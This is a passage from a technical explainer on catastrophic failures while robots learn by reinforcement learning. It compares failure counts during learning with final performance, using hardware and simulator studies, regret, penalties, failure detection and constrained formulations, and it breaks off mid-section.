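# Catastrophic failures while a robot learns: reinforcement learning on hardware and in simulators

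## How a robot learns by trial and error, on hardware and in a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a numerical score (the reward) for the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that later scores are higher. Robots have learned to walk, handle objects and race drones this way. Errors are part of the method, and on a physical robot a fall can crack a leg or a collision can hurt someone nearby. A catastrophic failure is an event that injures someone, breaks something or ends the run, and that an ordinary reset cannot undo. A robot can have several of these failures and still become very good at its task, so judging whether a training method is safe requires counting the failures during learning as well as testing the trained robot.

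Many robots learn through simulator-based training, in which every action happens inside a computer model of the robot and its surroundings. In on-line learning, the physical robot takes the actions while the algorithm is still changing its behaviour. Both methods can use the same calculations, but a fall during on-line learning can damage the robot.

### A four-legged robot learning to walk

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that weighs 1.2 kg, has two motors in each leg and costs about $2,200 in parts. The team built it for researchers who normally work only with simulators, and copied its shape from a simulated creature that such researchers have long used as a test.

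Several times a second the robot takes stock of its situation, or *state*. For the Open Ant this amounts to 24 numbers: eight joint angles, eight joint speeds, six readings of how the body is turning and accelerating, and two numbers for the direction of the goal relative to the robot's heading. (Strictly this is an observation, since no sensor on the robot measures how slippery the floor is.) The robot then takes an *action*, which here means eight target positions, one for each joint. The *reward* is the distance that the robot has moved in the wanted direction since the previous step,

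$$r_t = (\mathbf{p}_t - \mathbf{p}_{t-1})\cdot \mathbf{u}_t ,$$

where $\mathbf{p}_t$ is its position, which an overhead camera tracks, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is an arrow of length one pointing the right way. Walking backwards earns a negative reward. Nothing in this formula refers to falls, heat or broken parts, so a gait that ruins the motors scores as well as a gentle one of the same speed. Other designers do put such terms in. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained a commercial quadruped with a reward that subtracts points for slips, falls and high motor torque.

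The *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, and learning means changing those numbers. Lupu and colleagues tried two algorithms. With one, the robot made a decision every 0.12 seconds for 80 minutes, about 40,000 in all. After each decision, the algorithm recorded the state, the action, the reward and the state that followed. It used these records to gradually shift the policy towards actions that had led to more reward. With the other, simpler algorithm, the robot was walking at 2 to 4 centimetres per second within about an hour.

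Most experiments divide this stream of decisions into *episodes*, each of which is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit. Naik and colleagues ended an episode after 1,000 steps or when the robot fell. The Open Ant learned without episodes. Whenever it strayed more than 30 centimetres from the centre of its arena, the rewarded direction flipped to point back inwards, so nobody had to carry the robot back to the start.

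The rewards of an episode add up to its *return*. Since chance affects both the robot's choices and the world's response, algorithms aim at the average, or expected, return of a policy $\pi$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Some authors, including Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, add up the rewards without a discount.

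### Exploration, and why an unfinished policy fails more often

A robot that always repeated the best movement found so far would never come across a better one. Learning algorithms therefore make it *explore*, or try actions whose results are uncertain. The simpler algorithm on the Open Ant chose among eight ready-made leg movements, and about one time in four it picked at random. The other began with 2,000 purely random steps, which took roughly four minutes, instead of its usual 5,000. Lupu and colleagues cut the number because learning went about as well without the extra steps, and random actions could damage the robot.

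A policy fails more often while it is still learning, both because it explores and because it lacks data. At first, the numbers in the network are arbitrary or all zero, and there is no record of what happens when the robot leans far to the left with a front leg in the air, so the policy's action in that position is close to a guess. As the robot improves, it keeps getting into new positions for which there is no data. When it has just begun to take longer steps, for example, it tips over in ways that it never could while shuffling. A finished policy was trained on data from most of the situations it meets, and engineers usually switch exploration off before they use it.

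In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) separate the two causes, though on a very small scale. They simulated a 60-kg quadruped learning to walk without tilting its body more than about 10 degrees. With their method, the robot exceeded this limit once in 50,000 time steps. When they reran the same policies without exploration, the robot never exceeded the limit, so they attributed that one breach to exploration.

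The risk may not fall steadily as a robot learns, so an hour of good walking does not prove that the dangerous part is over. When Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong moved to the physical robot, they started with a network initialized to zeros. The body's tilt grew slightly as the robot picked up speed, but stayed within the limit. Lupu and colleagues saw a simulated Open Ant drop to almost no reward after about 40 hours of learning and later recover. They saw a similar collapse on the real robot, and they do not know the cause.

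### What happens after a fall

A simulator stores the robot as a list of numbers in memory. After a fall, the program resets these numbers to their starting values and begins the next episode. Modern simulators do this for thousands of copies of the robot at once. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) describes the usual procedure. All the copies follow the current policy for a short stretch, then the algorithm pools their records and updates the policy. Each record shows whether the episode ended there. A copy that fails early goes back to the start and carries on. The paper proposes a variant that resets many copies together to save computing time. In this variant, a copy that fails early waits for the next scheduled group reset, and the only loss from the fall is a few moments of idle processor time.

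*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that this approach can cut training times for legged robots by multiple orders of magnitude. Naik and colleagues used a single consumer graphics card to run 8,192 copies of their quadruped for a total of 250 million steps in about 11 minutes, including three minutes to prepare the code. No episode lasted longer than 1,000 steps, so the run must have contained at least roughly 250,000 episodes. Robots can fall many times under these conditions. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports about 9,600 falls for a simulated quadruped during training, even with a separate controller designed to prevent them.

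When a robot falls in a laboratory, somebody has to notice, inspect it, repair it if necessary, put it back in position and restart the program. Ha and colleagues trained a 7-kg quadruped on hardware and hand-coded a routine for standing up, but each reset still took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole episode. If one in ten of Naik and colleagues' episodes had ended in a fall, and each reset had taken 12 seconds, the resets alone would have added up to more than 80 hours.

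People's time is the scarcer resource when a robot trains on hardware. According to Ha and colleagues, an earlier system for the same task needed hundreds of human interventions in a single training run. On flat ground, their own system needed no interventions in two runs and two in a third. It needed 20 to 30 on a soft mattress or on doormats, where the training area was smaller. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong added a wheeled frame with slack safety ropes for their 60-kg robot, and a three-second pause after every episode so that a person could turn the robot round. It completed five trials of almost an hour each without falling. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) describes a robot arm that does some of this work. The arm supports a humanoid robot on a treadmill and lifts it to restart when the humanoid's torso pitches too far or a sensor registers a large horizontal force.

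The damage and delay caused by a fall depend heavily on the machine. The two-legged robot in *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) fell 38 times on surfaces including concrete. The only damage was two failures from loose screws and glue, and after most falls its operators had it going again within 3 to 5 seconds. The Open Ant broke a leg during one of its learning trials, but its 3D-printed parts helped the experimenters get it walking again within ten minutes. A heavier robot with custom-made parts could take much longer to repair after the same accident.

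### Wear without any dramatic failure

Hardware also deteriorates when nothing goes visibly wrong. As the Open Ant learned, its feet struck the ground so many times that holes gradually wore through the plastic, and Lupu and colleagues printed rubbery "socks" for them. Walking also ground fine dust out of the fibreboard floor, which changed the friction underfoot. Leg housings cracked from accumulated stress. The team also traced brief losses of communication to a power plug that they believe was losing contact because of vibration during learning.

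Heat is another limit. Lupu and colleagues tested this by loading the robot until its joints stalled and leaving the motors to push for an hour. A knee motor on a cheaper version of the robot, at about $500, reached its 72°C cut-off temperature and shut down after about 30 minutes. The stronger motors on the standard version kept working.

Exploration makes the wear worse, because random commands jerk the joints back and forth. Ha and colleagues passed every command through a filter that smoothed out rapid changes to protect the motors. Simulators seldom include wear, so a simulated foot is in the same condition after 250 million steps as it was at the first. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list wear and tear among the effects that simulators typically do not capture, along with the changes in stiffness, play in the joints and vibration that it causes.

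Wear makes failures harder to count. The robot had not necessarily fallen on the day the holes appeared, so a count of falls could have missed the damage, even though the robot had physically changed since the policy began learning.

### Final performance and learning-phase failures

Two quantities are needed to compare training methods. Write $\pi_K$ for the policy after the last of $K$ updates. *Final performance* is the expected return of that policy,

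$$J(\pi_K),$$

which researchers estimate by switching learning off, running the finished policy many times and averaging the returns.

*Learning-phase failures* are the failures, of a stated kind, that occur between the first update and the last. If learning takes $N$ episodes, their number is

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in episode } i],$$

where the bracketed term, an indicator, equals 1 if a failure occurred in that episode and 0 if not. For a robot like the Open Ant, which learns without episodes, fixed stretches of time can take their place.

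$J(\pi_K)$ depends only on the final policy, but $F$ depends on every policy used during training and on the exploration added to each. Suppose a robot learns for 300 episodes, and its chance of falling is 50 per cent in each of the first hundred, 10 per cent in each of the next hundred and 1 per cent in each of the last hundred. The expected value of $F$ is then 50 + 10 + 1 = 61 falls, even though the finished robot would fall only about once in a hundred attempts when tested.

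The value of $F$ depends on which kind of failure is counted. In the simulated run in which Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong's quadruped once tilted too far, it did not fall over, so $F$ is 1 if failure means breaking the tilt limit and 0 if it means a fall. Any figure for $F$ also needs a label showing whether the failures happened on hardware or in a simulator. Ha and colleagues had a real robot, but they compared their algorithm with and without their safety method in a simulator, partly to avoid damaging the robot. They report about 40 falls during learning with the method and more than 100 without it.

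The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in the simulator and how it behaves on the physical robot. Aljalbout and colleagues measure it as the absolute difference between the policy's expected returns in the two settings, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$.

The gap between simulation and hardware can be wide. Naik and colleagues trained one policy on flat simulated ground without domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training. On a real flat surface, the policy walked about as well as their others, but on the side of a real slope the robot fell in nine trials out of ten. Those falls came after learning had stopped, so they count against the policy's performance but not towards $F$. Failure counts from a simulator, like returns measured there, may not carry over to hardware, because a method that halves a simulated robot's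 falls may help a real one less, or more. *SafeExplorer*, whose falls were all simulated, leaves hardware tests to future work.

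## Why final performance does not show the damage done while learning

Two training methods can end with equally good policies after very different numbers of failures. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, found this on a real robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector. Two comparison methods succeeded 71 and 70 per cent of the time but averaged 56 and 37 unsafe events per training session, respectively. The gap can be much wider in a simulator. In *SafeExplorer*, a simulated two-legged runner earned a similar final reward with the standard algorithm PPO and with the paper's own method, but it fell about 3,900 times while learning with PPO and about 15 times with the paper's method. That method relied on a recovery controller that had already had some falls. Counting those falls reduces the ratio of PPO's falls to the new method's from about 255 to about 21.

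Final performance is a reasonable basis for comparing algorithms when falls do no damage. Ray, Achiam and Amodei observed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers did most of their training in simulation, where safety concerns are minimal. They expected more training to move into the real world, because some things, such as how people interact with a machine, are hard to simulate. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, included a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes while they are still learning.

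### A helicopter that scored higher and crashed more

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) gives an early and detailed statement of the problem. Its algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), starts from a baseline policy, a controller that is already safe enough but not very good at the task. All the experiments ran in simulators.

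PI-SRL first copies the baseline into a memory of cases, each pairing a state with the action the baseline took there. At each step, the algorithm finds the stored case nearest to the current state. If that case lies within a set distance, the state counts as known and the algorithm repeats the stored action. Otherwise the baseline chooses the action, and the algorithm stores the new pair. In a simulated car-parking task, nearly every action came from the memory after 40 to 50 attempts.

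Then the exploration begins. In a known state, the machine takes the stored action plus a small random error,

$$a = a_{\text{stored}} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

If the noise carries the machine into an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the machine is back in a known one. The algorithm learns only from episodes whose total reward comes within 5 per cent of the best so far, and it replaces a stored action only when the noisy version turned out better than expected. The risk depends on the size of the noise, $\sigma$. The machine never tries anything new if $\sigma = 0$, but if $\sigma$ is large it can reach a dangerous state before the baseline has time to help. García and Fernández therefore began with very little noise and raised it until the policy was good or the damage became too great.

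García and Fernández took their hardest control task from a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. A simulated helicopter had to hover near a target point in wind for 6,000 steps. It crashed if it strayed more than 20 metres, moved faster than 5 metres per second, tilted more than 30 degrees or spun faster than two turns per second. Rewards were negative but rose towards zero as the helicopter hovered closer to the target, and a crash brought a large extra penalty. They compared PI-SRL with the competition's winner, which evolved a population of neural networks that included copies of safe controllers. They ran each method ten times, with 5,000 episodes per run.

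The winner's total reward averaged $-7.13 \times 10^7$. PI-SRL averaged $-7.57 \times 10^7$ at its best noise level, about 6 per cent worse, but the winner crashed significantly more often.

These totals add up the reward from all 5,000 learning episodes, not just final performance, and they include the losses from crashes. The method with more crashes still had the higher total, because its better hovering earned more than enough reward to offset them. A test of the finished policy would have shown even less of the damage, since all of that method's crashes happened early in learning.

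With a tenth of the noise, PI-SRL never crashed, but its total was $-18.01 \times 10^7$, more than twice the loss with the original noise. García and Fernández call the performance of the no-crash settings weak, though this one was still a large improvement on the copied baseline it started from, losing about 36,000 points per episode instead of 85,000. The parking task had a similar trade-off. The best-scoring setting hit a wall or the obstacle about 79 times in 500 attempts, while a setting with a hundredth of the noise had no collisions but parked only slightly better than the baseline.

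Neither PI-SRL nor the competition winner was better on both counts, so the choice between them depends on how bad a crash would be. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner crashed 100 more times per run. PI-SRL's deficit of 4.4 million points would then come to 44,000 points for each crash avoided, roughly what it lost in three ordinary episodes. Someone flying a real helicopter would gladly accept that loss to avoid a crash, but there is no reason to accept it in a simulator.

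The low crash counts also depended on the baseline being safe in the conditions the car faced. When García and Fernández tripled the random error in the simulated car's steering, the policy that had parked without a collision kept hitting the wall, even with exploration switched off.

### How long a better policy takes to pay for itself

The choice of method can depend on the setting. In an invented example, method A fails 400 times while learning, and its finished policy fails once per 1,000 episodes. Method B fails 20 times while learning, and its finished policy fails twice per 1,000 episodes.

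In a simulator A wins. Its 400 failures cost a little computing time, and its policy fails half as often. On hardware the failures during learning count too, so the totals after $n$ episodes of use are

$$T_A(n) = 400 + 0.001\,n, \qquad T_B(n) = 20 + 0.002\,n.$$

They are equal when $n = 380 / 0.001 = 380{,}000$.

| Episodes of use after learning | Total failures, Method A | Total failures, Method B |
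|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 410 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 220 |
| 380,000 | 780 | 780 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 | 2,020 |

If each episode takes a minute and the robot works eight hours every day, it needs more than two years to reach 380,000 episodes. Until then, the robot with the worse policy has failed fewer times in total.

A fleet reaches the break-even point sooner, because a finished policy is easy to copy. A hundred robots running the same policy reach a total of 380,000 episodes after 3,800 each, or about eight days of work. A thousand robots get there within a day. For a manufacturer that trains one robot and sells thousands, the 400 failures may be worth accepting. But if every robot has to learn for itself, perhaps because each one works in a different building, each has its own 400 failures and still needs 380,000 episodes to break even.

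The calculation treats all failures as equally bad, but they may not be. A robot in training can fall onto a mat with an engineer standing by, while the same robot in use might fall on a customer. If a failure in use is ten times as bad as one during learning, a single robot breaks even after 38,000 episodes. If the wild movements of a half-trained policy do more damage than the occasional stumble of a finished one, the break-even point comes later.

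### The robot has to survive the learning phase

The totals above also apply only if someone can repair the robot after each failure and continue training. If a failure destroys the robot, learning stops and there is no finished policy to test.

When each episode carries a probability $p$ of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving $N$ episodes is $(1-p)^N$. With a 1 per cent risk per episode, the chance of getting through 500 episodes is

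$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066,$$

or about 0.7 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of finishing those 500 episodes, the robot would need a risk below about 1 in 4,700 per episode. A real robot's risk changes as it learns, in which case the chance of survival is the product of the separate chances, $\prod_i (1-p_i)$, and a few very dangerous episodes at the start can ruin it.

This makes Method A look worse on hardware. Suppose one failure in a hundred destroys the robot. A robot learning with Method B has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving its 20 failures. With Method A, the chance of surviving 400 is under 2 per cent, and a laboratory that replaced each lost robot and continued would lose about four on average.

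Final performance can also mislead readers of hardware results, because it exists only for runs that reached the end. If a laboratory's robot is destroyed in half of the runs, and the laboratory averages the returns from the other half, that average can still be excellent.

### Why regret does not replace the count

Learning theory already has a measure that covers the whole learning phase. *Regret* is the reward lost by learning instead of following the best policy, $\pi^*$, from the start:

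$$R(N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\,J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_i)\,\big],$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy used in episode $i$. A method with low regret learns quickly and wastes little reward on the way.

But regret counts a failure only by the reward lost. Suppose the best policy earns 10 points per episode. A cautious robot that never falls and earns 8 points in each of 100 episodes has a regret of 200. A reckless robot that earns 10 points in each of 80 episodes and nothing in the 20 that end in a fall has the same regret.

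Total regret can also keep growing under the usual theoretical guarantee, which is only that *average* regret per step shrinks towards zero as learning goes on. If a robot's failures grew with the square root of the number of episodes, it would have failed 100 times after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 times after a million, even though its average failure rate would have dropped from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that such guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable.

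They propose a different objective. The score at each step, $\mu_t$, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the learner tries to maximise the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t ,$$

which is the survival calculation again. The product runs over the actions taken while learning, so a good final policy cannot make up for a catastrophe on the way. Regret becomes the gap between the survival chance of a mentor and that of the learner, and Plaut and colleagues want this total gap, rather than its average, to shrink to zero. They prove that in general a learner that seldom asks the mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their positive result needs extra assumptions, among them that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. These are theorems, not experiments with robots.

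A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), distinguishes the product from a sum that measures total irreversible damage. The sum is more natural for a robot that occasionally loses a part, and the product for a robot that a single accident would damage beyond repair.

Some algorithms keep a separate regret for safety. They set a threshold, measure how far each episode's policy falls short of it, and add up the shortfalls. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, show that the usual way of adding them lets errors cancel. Imagine a drone whose safety score is its closest distance to a wall, with a target of 1 metre. It hits the wall on one flight and keeps 2 metres away on the next. The shortfalls are $+1$ and $-1$, so the regret is zero, although every second flight ends in a crash. Müller and colleagues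 instead count only the positive shortfalls,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0,\; c - V_i),$$

where $c$ is the threshold and $V_i$ is the expected safety score of the policy in episode $i$. They prove that their algorithm keeps this stricter sum growing more slowly than the number of episodes, so large violations become rare.

Even the stricter sum measures only the excess over what the threshold permits, not the total number of failures. If the threshold allows one fall per hundred episodes and the policy falls at exactly that rate, the robot will have fallen about 100 times after 10,000 episodes, but the policy's safety regret will be zero.

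Regret is still useful for measuring how efficiently a method explores. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) plots regret and the safety constraint separately over the course of learning. In its tests, regret was lowest with a moderate amount of exploration. Too little exploration failed to expand the region known to be safe, and too much reduced reward in the short term.

### Why a large penalty does not replace it either

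Another answer is to subtract so many points for a failure that no sensible policy would risk one. For the best possible policy, this works. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large the penalty must be in a world where each action has a predictable result. Once the robot enters an unsafe state it stays there, and it receives $-C$ at every step from then on. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to such a state within $H$ steps. At best, the robot earns the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ until then. A robot that stays safe earns at least the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ forever. With discount factor $\gamma$, the safe action is the better one if

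$$\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma} \;>\; \frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - \gamma^{H} C}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad C \;>\; \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 100$, $C$ has to exceed about 1.7 per step, or about 170 points in total once the robot has failed. If an unsafe action takes longer to cause a failure, discounting shrinks the penalty more, so $C$ has to be larger. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, under its own assumptions, such a threshold exists, and that above it the best policy for the penalised reward is also the best policy when failure is forbidden.

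Both results describe the policy after learning has succeeded, and they put no limit on the failures before that point. A robot that starts with no data cannot predict the 170-point penalty for falling until it has fallen, and it may need to fall in many different ways before it can predict a fall. García and Fernández's helicopter experiments included a rival method that estimated the probability of a crash from experience. At its more cautious settings, the method took about 3,000 of the 5,000 episodes to learn this estimate, and its crashes dropped considerably only after that. When the same method managed a simulated business, there were too few bankruptcies for it to learn the risk at all.

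Below the threshold, enough reward can outweigh a penalty. If a robot earns one point per metre and loses 100 points per fall, it gains from walking as long as it covers more than 100 metres between falls. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies this reasoning to published reward functions for self-driving cars, estimating for each the kilometres per collision at which driving and staying parked are equally good. Human drivers, including a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, appear towards the safe end of the same scale. Some of the published reward functions favour driving even at crash rates far higher than those of the human drivers.

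Raising the penalty can cause the opposite problem. A beginner that crashes every few metres does best by staying still, and then it learns nothing. *Reward (Mis)design* notes that whether a penalty discourages collisions without discouraging driving depends on how good the current policy is, so the effective penalty would generally have to rise as the driving improves. In a passage that VentureBeat (2019) quoted, OpenAI suggested choosing an acceptable collision rate in advance and adjusting the penalty during training until the agent meets it. This avoids guessing the right penalty, but the algorithm detects that the penalty is too low from collisions that have already happened, so someone still has to count the collisions during training.

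### When failures are worth having

An objection to this is that failures are useful data, because a robot that never approaches the limits of its abilities may never learn where they are.

For *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017), Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta built a drone to collide with things, using a hobby model with a protective hull. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flying, or about once every 12 seconds. It picked a random direction, flew straight until its accelerometer registered a collision, returned to its starting point and picked another direction. Gandhi and colleagues trained a first policy on these flights and then used it to collect harder examples, in which the drone crashed only where the policy failed.

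The researchers used the collisions to label the data. They took images from the beginning of each flight as examples of when to go straight on and images from just before the impact as examples of when not to, and ignored the images in between. A neural network learned to tell the two kinds apart. To steer, the drone ran the network on the left part of the camera image, the whole image and the right part, and turned towards the side that looked clearer.

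Gandhi and colleagues tested the trained drone in six indoor environments, two of which had been in the training data. In a corridor with glass doors, it flew 28 metres on average before a collision. The average was 3 metres with a method that estimated depth from the camera image, and 84 metres with human pilots who saw only the same image. In a hallway full of chairs, the trained drone averaged 87 metres and the human pilots 69.

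The objection holds in this case for two reasons. First, the crashes were cheap because the hulls were easy to replace, and Gandhi and colleagues call the cost of catastrophic failure "negligible". Most of the 11,500 collisions were not catastrophes, since the drone flew back and started again. Second, the crashes supplied information that was hard to get more safely. Human pilots avoid obstacles, so recordings of their flights contain few examples of the view just before a collision, and policies trained in simulators worked poorly in cluttered rooms.

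Learning from collisions would be expensive with a heavier or costlier machine. If one collision in a thousand had destroyed the drone, the experiment would have used up about a dozen drones, which a laboratory could afford. Losing a dozen 60-kg quadrupeds would be much harder to afford, and no amount of data would justify the same approach around people.

A robot does not learn from every failure. PI-SRL discards episodes that score far below the best, so its crashes damaged the simulated helicopter without improving the policy. A neural network can also forget what it learned from a rare catastrophe after it stops experiencing it. Even when crashes help, the first hundred may teach much more than the last thousand. Gandhi and colleagues compared their drone with other ways of flying, but not with the same network trained on fewer crashes, so their results do not show how many of the 11,500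 crashes the network needed.

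## Deciding what counts as a catastrophe and how many are acceptable

Gandhi and colleagues could tolerate thousands of collisions, but not every team can. Before a robot starts to learn, the people responsible for it need to decide which events count as failures and how many of each kind they will accept. If they decide afterwards, they can pick whichever definition makes the count look small.

### A scale of events

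| Event | Example | What it takes to put right |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | A robot arm traps a technician's hand against a table | Medical treatment, if anything can |
| Broken robot | A humanoid lands on its head and smashes its camera | Repair or a replacement robot |
| Broken object | An arm pushes a glass into a wall | A new glass |
| Failure that needs a person | A ball rolls off the table, out of the arm's reach | Someone puts the ball back |
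| Fall with recovery | A quadruped tips over and stands up by itself | A few seconds |
| Near miss | A drone passes within centimetres of a wall | Nothing |

Injuries, broken robots and broken objects are catastrophic failures because an ordinary reset can't undo them. A ball on the floor is usually a nuisance, but it ends the run if the robot is learning overnight in an empty building. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) groups all events that require a person to step in as "intervention-requiring failures". Counting these failures is a good way to measure human labour, but the count doesn't distinguish a ball on the floor from a damaged arm.

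How serious a fall is depends on the robot. The robot in *Berkeley Humanoid* came through nearly all of its falls undamaged, whereas *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that one uncontrolled fall can disable a humanoid weighing 30 to 80 kg. *ToddlerBot* (2025) describes a 3.5-kg humanoid that withstands up to seven falls before it breaks. The last fall need not be harder than the others, so earlier falls that looked harmless may each have weakened the part that broke.

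Near misses do no harm, but they are usually more common than accidents, so they give earlier warning. They need a numerical definition, or two observers will count them differently. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly among moving obstacles. One of the methods they compared subtracted points whenever the drone entered the safety margin around an obstacle or was on course to enter it within half a second. The same condition could define a near miss.

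### Error states and yes-or-no labels

Theorists usually reduce the scale to a single line between failure and everything else. García and Fernández, following earlier work, define an *error state* as one in which the robot's control of the task ends with damage or injury to itself or to anything else. Episodes can also end normally, in a harmless final state. The risk of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the probability that an episode starting there ends in the set of error states, $\Phi$:

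$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = \Pr\big(\text{the episode ends in } \Phi \,\big|\, s_0 = s,\ \pi\big).$$

The risk is 1 in an error state and 0 in a harmless final state.

Error states are *absorbing*, meaning that a robot that enters one stays there for the rest of the episode. An episode can then contain at most one failure, so the number of failures equals the number of failed episodes. This definition suits a helicopter crash but not a ball that rolls out of bounds while the episode continues.

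Li and colleagues measured failures differently in simulation and on hardware. In simulation they counted episodes that contained a failure, and their method had 43.6 per cent fewer than the comparison method. On a real robot arm they plotted the time steps spent in failure over 50 training episodes, and they report a 73.1 per cent reduction. Their system ran at about five steps per second, so a ball that stayed out of bounds for four seconds would add 20 to a count of steps but only 1 to a count of episodes. The larger percentage is therefore not evidence that the method works better on hardware than in simulation.

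A yes-or-no label also doesn't record how severe a failure is. Li and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to any failure and 0 otherwise, so a method that lets ten balls roll away counts as twice as bad as one that breaks five robot arms.

Meng and colleagues weighted impacts by body part when they trained a simulated humanoid to fall with less damage. They multiplied the force on each part by 1,000 for fragile parts such as the head and hands, by 1 for parts such as the shins and shoulders, and by 0.5 for sturdy parts such as the torso and thighs. A blow to the head therefore counts 2,000 times as much as an equally hard blow to the torso. The weights reflect what each part costs to replace and how much the robot depends on it.

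Repairs can be weighted and added together because they have prices. To add injuries to the same total, someone would have to decide how many broken cameras equal a broken finger, and a low total could then hide an injury. Keeping a separate count and limit for each level of the scale avoids this.

### Detecting failures on hardware

A simulator can report every contact and its force. On hardware, somebody has to choose a sensor and a rule for detecting each kind of event, and any failures these miss are not counted.

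One rule is to count a collision when a sensor reads more than a set force, such as 50 newtons. Too low a threshold would count ordinary footsteps as collisions, and too high a threshold would miss a gentle push that snaps a thin part. Some robots have no suitable sensor. Meng and colleagues' humanoid had no onboard force readings, so their system recognises a fall from the tilt and rotation of the pelvis and the angles and speeds of the joints.

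The system learned from 81,920 simulated runs in which the team upset a walking robot with shoves, slips, delays and faulty sensor readings. The team could not say exactly when a stumble became a fall, so they labelled the first two thirds of the time before impact as safe and the last 100 milliseconds as falling, and ignored the time in between. If the robot hit the ground after three seconds, the first two seconds counted as safe and the last tenth of a second as falling.

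A keep-out zone is a region the robot or an object must not enter. Li and colleagues tracked objects with a camera and counted a failure when a ball crossed a boundary or an object touched a wall. The tracking updated about five times per second. An object sliding at one metre per second moves about 20 centimetres between updates, so it could hit the wall and bounce away undetected. The rule could also overcount failures, because Li and colleagues only assumed the object was fragile and treated every collision with the wall as a breakage.

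A zone can also be a range of postures. For a simulated humanoid learning to walk, Mestres and colleagues required the base of the body to stay at least 67 centimetres above the ground and to lean no more than about 20 degrees sideways or 29 degrees forwards or backwards.

People can label damage that no sensor detects, such as a hairline crack or a bent finger, by watching the training, or by inspecting the robot and reviewing video afterwards. This is slow, and observers get tired and disagree about borderline cases, so they need a written rule before they start.

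If a detector catches each failure with probability $q$, the expected number in the log is $qF$, where $F$ is the true number. For example, if a robot falls 40 times and its detector catches 80 per cent of falls, the log will contain about 32. When detection rates differ between methods, the method with more failures can look safer. If one method causes 30 hard falls and an accelerometer catches 90 per cent of them, while another causes 40 slow collapses and it catches 60 per cent, the log will contain 27 failures for the first method and 24 for the second.

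The error is more serious when the learning algorithm takes its cost from the same detector. Nothing then discourages the failures the detector misses, and the policy may drift towards them.

A team can estimate $q$ by reviewing video of a random sample of episodes. If the reviewer finds ten falls and the log contains eight of them, $q$ is about 0.8, and dividing the logged count by 0.8 gives a rough correction. False alarms inflate the count. A detector that makes 50 judgements per second, with one false alarm per 1,000 judgements, gives a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

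### Four ways to write a limit

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost $c$ for undesirable events and a limit $\xi$ on the expected cost of an episode:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \xi .$$

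If a fall costs 1, everything else costs 0 and the discount factor $\gamma_c$ is 1, then $J_C$ is the expected number of falls per episode. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) call this one of the most popular ways to write a safety limit. One reason is that the cost has the same mathematical form as the return, so an algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and proceed much as usual.

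Discounting the cost can make the limit ineffective. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a fall at step 300 adds only $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$ to the discounted cost, so a policy that fell at step 300 of every episode would satisfy a limit of 0.05.

A *limit at every step* requires the cost to stay below a threshold at each moment, with certainty:

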